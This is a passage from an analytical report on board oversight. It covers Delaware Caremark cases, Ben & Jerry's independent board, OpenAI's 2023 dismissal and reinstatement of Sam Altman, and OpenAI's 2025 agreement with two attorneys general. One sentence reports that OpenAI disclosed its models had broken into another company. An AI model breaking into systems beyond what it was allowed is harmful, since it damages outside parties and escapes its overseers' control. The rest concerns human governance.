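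*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court decision, gave the doctrine more force. In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. A shareholder alleged, using the company's own records, that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the minutes recorded no board discussion of them. The directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and that managers dealt with safety as part of normal operations. The court replied that this did not show any effort by the board itself, and let the case proceed.

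The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream. Judges have since applied the same reasoning to a drug developer's compliance with clinical rules and to a car-parts company's financial reporting, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

Boeing's case followed two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had set up no safety oversight before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, and that it ignored warning signs between then and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 (The D&O Diary, 2021).

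In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the judge examined the board's arrangements much as the Supreme Court had examined Blue Bell's. No committee was directly responsible for aeroplane safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure requiring managers to report on it, so the information it received was occasional and mostly favourable. According to the shareholders' pleadings, Boeing had also publicly described safety monitoring that the board had not carried out. Anyone relying on the company's account would have been misled, and only the internal papers gave grounds to dispute it.

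The judge also drew conclusions from gaps in Boeing's records. Weil (2021) reports that if the records Boeing handed over contained nothing in the directors' favour on some point, the court could reasonably infer that nothing of the kind existed. This gives directors a reason to keep good minutes. SB 21 creates an opposing incentive by making it harder for shareholders to look beyond the formal records. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advised boards to check the oversight duties in their committees' charters and the regular reports they receive from inside the company.

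Boeing's independent directors had the formal independence that the stock exchange requires and the power to demand information, but they allegedly never set up a way to get it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) describes the court decision in their case as one of several in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

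The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it took the shareholders' allegations as true. It let most of the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports, and the allegations never reached trial. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the money compensated the company for its own losses. Passengers' families had to bring separate claims.

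*Caremark* is also an easy standard to meet. A board fails it only by having almost no oversight system or by knowingly ignoring problems. A safety committee that met four times a year, accepted reassuring slides from managers and asked few questions would probably pass. An AI developer has avoided Boeing's alleged mistake if its committee charter assigns responsibility for dangerous models and its minutes show regular discussion of them, but outsiders would still have to find out whether those discussions ever changed a decision.

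### The board that Unilever could not dismiss

The directors in these studies and lawsuits all ultimately answered to shareholders. Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company, tried a different arrangement. Most of what follows comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a working paper by two Harvard legal scholars.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for progressive causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever bought it. To win agreement to the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them, including the chief executive. The other nine were independent. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove any of them.

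Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive. The independent directors had primary responsibility for the company's "social mission" and for the integrity of the brand, including the power to block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with it. This board did very well on the test of appointment and removal, at least on paper. Its power to stop a decision was much narrower, because all the staff who would carry out its decisions worked for the chief executive Unilever had appointed.

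The board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If so, independent directors changed a commercial decision on a known date, which is evidence outsiders seldom get. Tensions were also frequent, and the directors considered suing more than once.

The board and Unilever broke openly over Israel. A local licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream there since the late 1980s, and his sales included territories that Israel has occupied since 1967. Activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories around 2014. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the company announced that it would stop selling in the territories and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Ben & Jerry's chief executive, a Unilever appointee,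 added to the announcement that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board disowned that statement the same day.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, and Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), an article in *Fortune*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. It is unclear how much of this the ice cream decision caused, because Unilever published disappointing results in the same week and rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive later left, but the news report they cite for this mentions a failed takeover bid, the "GSK debacle", and an activist investor.

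In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, the licensee the directors had tried to drop, by transferring to him the rights to run the business in Israel and the occupied territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He now owned the local business and no longer needed his licence renewed. Unilever had bypassed the directors, although they kept their seats and their veto over the brand.

The board sued, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed over which groups qualified, and an arbitrator found Unilever's first refusal to consent reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024.

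Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in late 2025. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. This removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the changes stand, the owner will have unseated directors who supposedly could not be removed by rewriting the bylaws.

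### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call directors of this kind "self-appointed mission guardians". They choose their own successors and can override investors to serve a stated purpose. The usual worry is that they will do too little. A company that needs billions of dollars has to please investors and large business partners, its founder may be hard to replace, and employees who own shares want the price to rise. Guardians with no money or constituency behind them may give in to all of these pressures.

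Fried and Reiter also worry that guardians may do too much. Directors who answer to shareholders can lose their seats if they gamble recklessly, and any shares they own may fall in value. Guardians face neither penalty. A company also can't easily reward them for serving the mission well, because a goal like benefiting society has no agreed measure. Guardians may therefore take a dramatic step that hurts both investors and the cause they meant to serve, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They see OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a second example, and they think the danger helps explain why Anthropic lets a large majority of shareholders override its trust.

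Discussions of board independence often miss that protecting directors from dismissal removes one bad influence on them but does not make them well informed or prudent. No one can rely on the good sense of the first appointees either, because a board that chooses its own members may look quite different after twenty years. Mittal, for example, became chair eighteen years after Unilever's purchase. Fried told Gioino that designers of such boards should "imagine successors who are not as congenial".

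As a general theory, though, it rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-minded owners but no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where they see the mission as closely aligned with investors' interests. Investors could not remove the guardians at two of the three, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and both had a crisis. Two cases are weak evidence that such boards usually break down. Even if only one in three did, there would be a one in nine chance of both breaking down. The two breakdowns occurred over about 25 years of combined operation, 21 at Ben & Jerry's and four at OpenAI.

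The two companies also had little in common. Ben & Jerry's guardians held limited powers inside a small subsidiary and took a stand on a foreign conflict, an issue Fried and Reiter themselves consider outside the company's historical mission. OpenAI's directors fully controlled the business and said they could not trust its chief executive to be candid with them. An explanation that covers both cases has to be very general and may leave out what went wrong in each.

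The Ben & Jerry's directors achieved the opposite of their aim if they wanted the ice cream off the shelves in the occupied territories, since they made its sale there more secure. But they may have mainly wanted the company to take a public position, a possibility Fried and Reiter raise in a footnote. In that case they succeeded, at great cost to the company's owner. Fried and Reiter also give little weight to whatever the board achieved quietly in its first two decades, which is harder to document than a lawsuit.

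Their comparison also lacks a control group. They doubt that either crisis would have happened under normal directors, who answer to people with money at risk. Boeing had normal directors, yet the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and cost its shareholders far more than the $237.5 million settlement. Directors who answer to investors can fail investors and the public at once, and nobody has counted how often they do so compared with guardians.

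Fried discloses work as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute the paper covers, but does not name the dispute or the side. The account of Ben & Jerry's relies heavily on court filings, in which each party was arguing its case, and it often adopts Unilever's view of events, such as that the directors exceeded their mandate. The main facts, including the transfer to Zinger and the change of bylaws, do not depend on which side a reader takes. The judgement that the guardians were to blame for the outcome is more open to dispute, because Unilever and Magnum also made choices that led to it.

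Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a fast-moving technology and that guardians inside a company could benefit society, but they say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is desirable on balance. They warn regulators not to count on companies adopting such boards voluntarily. They think guardians at one or two developers would achieve little, because competitors without guardians would take up the profitable projects that the guardians turned down.

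## OpenAI in November 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were set to leave the board. The record is unusually full for a dispute between a board and management, because most of the people involved later had to describe it under oath.

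### A small board with complete control

Six people sat on the board that morning. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

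The directors governed a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company that employed the staff and sold the products. Microsoft held 49 percent of that company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but only the nonprofit's directors could elect or remove directors. Fried and Reiter think the directors probably had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI had advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

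When OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal, it said that most of its directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. This was true of the four directors who remained, three of whom were outsiders, but outsiders had held only half of the six seats when the decision was made. OpenAI could claim an independent majority on that six-member board only by counting Altman as independent. Fried and Reiter list him among the independent directors of the time, who could have no financial interest in the company, although no stock exchange would count a serving chief executive as independent.

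The three outsiders also lacked the votes to dismiss Altman on their own and needed Sutskever, an employee with a large stake in the company. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. If those seats had been filled, the vote might have gone the other way.

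### From the memo to the reinstatement

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

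On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The board dismissed Altman on a video call at noon on Friday. Altman later testified that the only reason they would give was that he had not been consistently candid, and that he warned them a blog post was a terrible way to announce his dismissal. The board published its statement anyway, without an example of what he had concealed. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chair but wanted to keep as an executive, resigned.

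Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's executives and a group of investors led by Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever identified in testimony as Toner, answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he disagreed. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. According to Sutskever, he was very unhappy about the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and it quickly failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

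On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that it stood by its decision to dismiss Altman because his lack of transparency had made proper supervision impossible. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

By Monday, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The number of signatures later passed 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

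The board gave in on Tuesday. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as the third director. Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

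### Why the directors gave way

Nobody had the legal power to remove these directors. They could have stayed, in full control of a company with perhaps 70 employees.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable because they could resign together and still keep their colleagues, their boss and a salary. Many also owned shares in OpenAI, which would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's role as an effort to steady OpenAI. The texts that Field quotes suggest a larger role. In one, Altman told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. If that is accurate, OpenAI's biggest investor helped set the terms for a board over which it had no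 formal say.

The board's silence helped its opponents. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, but they did. Many of them liked Altman, and the directors had given them only a vague phrase to justify dismissing him. Much of the detail behind the board's case had come from Murati, who did not tell her colleagues this. She testified that the board had failed to follow a process that people could trust, and The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Yet early on that Monday she had texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons". Toner complained that Murati waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Whether or not that is fair to Murati, the directors had built their case on her evidence and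 made her interim chief executive without securing her public support.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee in charge of it, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Neither man had taken part in the dismissal, so they were better placed to judge it than anyone on the old board. But both had joined through the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had deceived the directors would have reopened the crisis that the deal had settled.

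WilmerHale was asked to review the events around the dismissal. Its lawyers also looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board or that the lawyers found themselves. They read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, a level of access to an AI developer that few outsiders ever get.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that it did not publish the report. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

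- the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, and not concern about product safety, the pace of development or finances;
- the old board's public statement gave an accurate account of its decision and its reasons;
- the directors acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond;
- they had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

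The last finding sets a very low bar, because hardly anything a chief executive does *obliges* a board to dismiss them. This board needed no particular grounds to dismiss Altman. The summary also omits what readers most needed to know, whether Altman had misled the directors. The finding that the public statement accurately recounted the board's reasons establishes only what the directors believed, and they could have been wrong. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) presented the carefully worded findings as an acquittal in its headline, although the article itself kept the qualification.

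Altman rejoined the board the same day, and OpenAI announced three new directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and extra board committees. These are sensible structural changes, but they don't show how the new board would treat a chief executive it doubted.

WilmerHale's review had the access that makes such evidence strong, but OpenAI kept the report private, so the public has only the company's self-report of what the review found. Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, was most concerned by her sense that the firm had not told the public what really happened, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), The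 Verge's live blog from the courtroom.

### What the witnesses swore to

Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity he had funded. The dismissal was a side issue in *Musk v. Altman*, but lawyers on both sides spent days on it at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. It didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee him. Zilis, who was also a director then, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence calls for some caution, but she and Toner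 agree on this point and both were in a position to know.

McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner spoke of a pattern of behaviour with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

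The directors believed that, as part of that pattern, Altman had not been open about his interest in OpenAI's startup fund, according to Field and Lopatto (2026) on the same live blog. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund and had held the position only temporarily, for tax reasons (Lopatto and Field, 2026, also for The Verge). His testimony addresses the suspicion that he profited but does not settle whether he had told the board about his interest.

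Another part concerned Toner's seat. In October 2023 she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, but that director denied having said so. Sutskever also thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner. People on both sides of the dismissal were therefore discussing who should sit on the board weeks before it happened.

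The most serious allegation was about safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever's memo describes a similar claim, but it does not independently corroborate her account, because Sutskever admitted that his information came from Murati. He also admitted that he never asked Kwon, whose opinion was in dispute, and that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

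That section of the memo also seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for Altman's dismissal. Both can be true if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but could not rely on what Altman said, including about safety checks. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". But a reader of OpenAI's summary would not have guessed that the file against Altman included a disputed safety review.

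The sworn evidence supports the review on the board's methods. Toner accepted that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give their side and that the directors never pulled their personnel files. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo named several people the directors might talk to, but he knew of no discussion about contacting any of them. He told the lawyers he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

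Altman denied the charge of dishonesty, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board". He blamed the conflict on misunderstandings and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

None of these witnesses was neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Murati and Sutskever had both founded competing AI companies. But Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible. He put his remaining stake at about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. The testimony is fairly strong evidence that the board was poorly informed, because the directors knew that first-hand. It is weaker evidence that Altman meant to deceive them, because so much of it came from Murati.

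### The experts and the verdict

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain what a nonprofit's board ought to do. Schizer told the jury that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He said a board could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information, or one who skipped a safety review and misled colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought the nonprofit had given up value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft, and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return.

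Schizer's testimony assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. The lawyer also noted that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it lacked the money to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more. This exchange was about the nonprofit's wealth, but a charity can be very rich while its directors know little about the company it controls. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that OpenAI called three experts of its own to rebut Schizer.

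On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk said he would appeal.

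The jury ruled on a deadline and never reached Musk's allegations, so the verdict does not support the statement OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, made to reporters that jurors had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts" (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). Even a verdict on those allegations would not have settled whether the directors were right about Altman, because the claims concerned OpenAI's obligations arising from its charitable purpose and Musk's donations.

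### The 2023 board under the seven tests

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Pass on paper | Only directors could choose or remove directors, but Altman was one of them and testified that keeping Zilis on the board was "a close call for me personally" |
| Financial and personal ties | Mostly pass | The three outsiders held no equity, though Sutskever held a great deal |
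| Overlap | Fail | One board governed the nonprofit and controlled the company, and half its members were company executives |
| Information | Fail | Directors missed the launch of ChatGPT and depended on two executives for the evidence against a third |
| Power to stop a decision | Partial | The board controlled everything in law, but OpenAI could launch a major product without telling it |
| Time, expertise, staff and budget | Weak | Toner knew AI policy, but Sutskever thought the board inexperienced, and it conducted no real inquiry of its own |
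| Record | One case | The board dismissed the chief executive and reversed itself within five days |

OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a different kind of tie, to the competitor Anthropic. Toner had once been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. The link is remote and would not count under a stock exchange's independence rules, but the directors' opponents could use it against them once a merger with Anthropic had come up.

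This board failed because it could not keep its decision from being reversed, and none of the seven tests covers that. Outsiders can partly check for this weakness in advance by asking whether the directors have a successor who has agreed to serve and to defend the decision, and whether the largest investor is free to hire the staff. In November 2023, the directors had no such successor, and the largest investor was free to hire the staff.

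### Whether the directors harmed their own mission

Fried and Reiter argue that dismissing Altman nearly wiped out the investors and then backfired, because the researchers with the strongest reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left to found competitors. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. Testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, gives this view some support. She told the jury that the new directors lacked the old ones' safety experience, and that OpenAI told her team in 2024 that it would be dissolved.

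The directors answer that they could not serve the mission under a chief executive they did not believe. In a May 2024 interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman had for years made it very hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting events and in some cases "outright lying to the board". McCauley told the court that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. On this view, if the directors had kept Altman, they would have retained their seats and legal powers without knowing what they were supervising.

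Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI after the crisis with OpenAI before it. A fairer comparison would be with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, which nobody knows. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new idea better suited to a new company, and he might have left even without the crisis. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have acted for reasons unrelated to safety. But the directors also failed by their own standard. They wanted a chief executive the board could supervise, and they ended up restoring the one they distrusted and giving up the board seats that might have let them supervise him.

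Fried and Reiter attribute the crisis to the directors' insulation from investors. Perhaps directors who answered to investors would have consulted Microsoft first and decided against the dismissal. But the testimony fits a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that four directors rushed a decision they had not investigated properly and were not ready to explain. Directors elected by shareholders could make the same mistakes, and their employees could walk out too.

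## OpenAI's 2025 agreement with two attorneys general and its first year

In December 2024, thirteen months after its board crisis, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the company, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to change the plan. The version they accepted in October 2025 lets the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoint the company's directors. It also sets written conditions that outsiders can hold the board to, which they did not have for the 2023 board.

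### From the first plan to the agreement

The two states had a say in OpenAI's recapitalization because the company began as a charity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

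In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. On 27 October it agreed to terms with Bonta's office, which are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Jennings announced similar terms the next day. In return, neither official objected to the restructuring.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, compared the outcome with both the first plan and the structure OpenAI had used since 2019.

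| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the directors and has a veto over safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern artificial general intelligence once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
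| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19 percent, going by press reports | 26 percent, plus a warrant for more shares |

The nonprofit's position is much stronger than it would have been under the December 2024 plan, but weaker than it was when the directors dismissed Sam Altman.

The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to want fast growth, because the Foundation would receive extra shares if the company's share price rose at least tenfold within fifteen years. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. A tenfold rise would bring that to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could bias decisions about when to release a model.

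### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC and a right to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells itself or gives any other shareholders a vote on directors.

The Foundation can remove directors, but so can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, as Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Investors are therefore unlikely to take over the board this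 way, but they could threaten to remove a single director who repeatedly opposed them.

On most questions, the company's directors balance profit against the public purpose, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, and the charter expressly forbids them to weigh shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain considers this requirement critical but regrets that it does not cover other matters where profit and the mission conflict, such as lobbying.

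The rule is hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons. A director who wants to release a model quickly for the revenue can argue that an early release brings the benefits of AI to more people. Minutes written at the time might show which reason prevailed. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require such records for important safety decisions, but the memorandum does not require them.

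### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The committee was supposed to check Altman's decisions as chief executive, but he was one of its members. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who had recently joined the board, became its chair.

A board resolution dated 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's powers. The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes one phrase from it, about overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment", and adds terms of its own:

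- The SSC belongs to the Foundation and not to the company.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company regularly sends its directors.

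These terms are more precise than anything available to the 2023 board, which could dismiss the chief executive but had no separate procedure for stopping a product. The approval right is the least certain part because OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviews the agreement's first ten months, also points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the committee must approve a risky test of an unreleased model.

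The memorandum does not expressly allow the SSC to hire experts. It does require the company to lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The directors could use this clause to give the committee a full-time staff.

### What the states can check

The attorneys general get information mainly through meetings and notices. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available once a quarter. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in control of the company, a change to its mission or a reduction in the Class N rights. It must also give notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but there is no minimum period for that notice.

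Bonta may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. He could not use this clause to send a technical team to investigate a failed safety test. The notice clause does not give him a veto, so he would presumably have to go to court to stop a transaction he opposed.

The memorandum sets no penalties for a breach. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

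Some details suggest that the Foundation had little separation from the company at the start. The lawyer who signed for the nonprofit was a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

### The terms after thirteen months

Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement term by term in September 2026. The table uses its findings and adds later events up to early December.

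| Term | What is known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | It still holds the Class N shares | Met |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | The charter includes the rule, but the directors' reasoning is private | Met on paper |
| SSC remains a Foundation committee with an approval right | It remains one, but the contract is private | Partly known |
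| SSC can halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay | Met |
| SSC chair stays off the company's board | Kolter is on the Foundation's board only | Met |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 | Met |
| Most company directors are independent | True if only employees fail the test | Disputed |
| Audit, pay and nominating committees have only independent members | No public confirmation that they exist | Unknown |
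| Company provides the staff and resources the Foundation needs | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight | Doubtful |
| Company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report appears to have come out | Apparently late |
| Officials and executives meet regularly | Nothing public | Unknown |
| States get notice of major changes and may hire experts to review them | No known event has required it | Untested |

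Most of the terms OpenAI has clearly met concern who holds board seats or shares. Whether it has met the terms on information and resources is mostly unknown or in doubt. The missing annual report adds to the uncertainty, because it was the only document the agreement required OpenAI to publish regularly.

### Nine of eleven directors on both boards

According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, nine of the Foundation board's eleven members also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Christiano. The nine can therefore outvote these two on any question that goes to the full Foundation board, including whether to remove one of the nine.

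OpenAI added three directors in 2026. The first two were David Vélez, founder and head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that both men joined both boards and that the appointments looked like preparation for a share listing. OpenAI announced them on 21 July, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into another company. Nothing links the two announcements, but the new directors' expertise was in finance.

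Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a nonprofit alignment research group. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. As an observer, he can hear the company's arguments first-hand without owing its investors any duty.

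*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that it was a response to bad publicity. But OpenAI made the appointment six weeks before the deadline, and if it had wanted a compliant director, it could have found someone who knew far less about the subject. The memorandum's phrase "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board, but even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that a newcomer satisfied the term.

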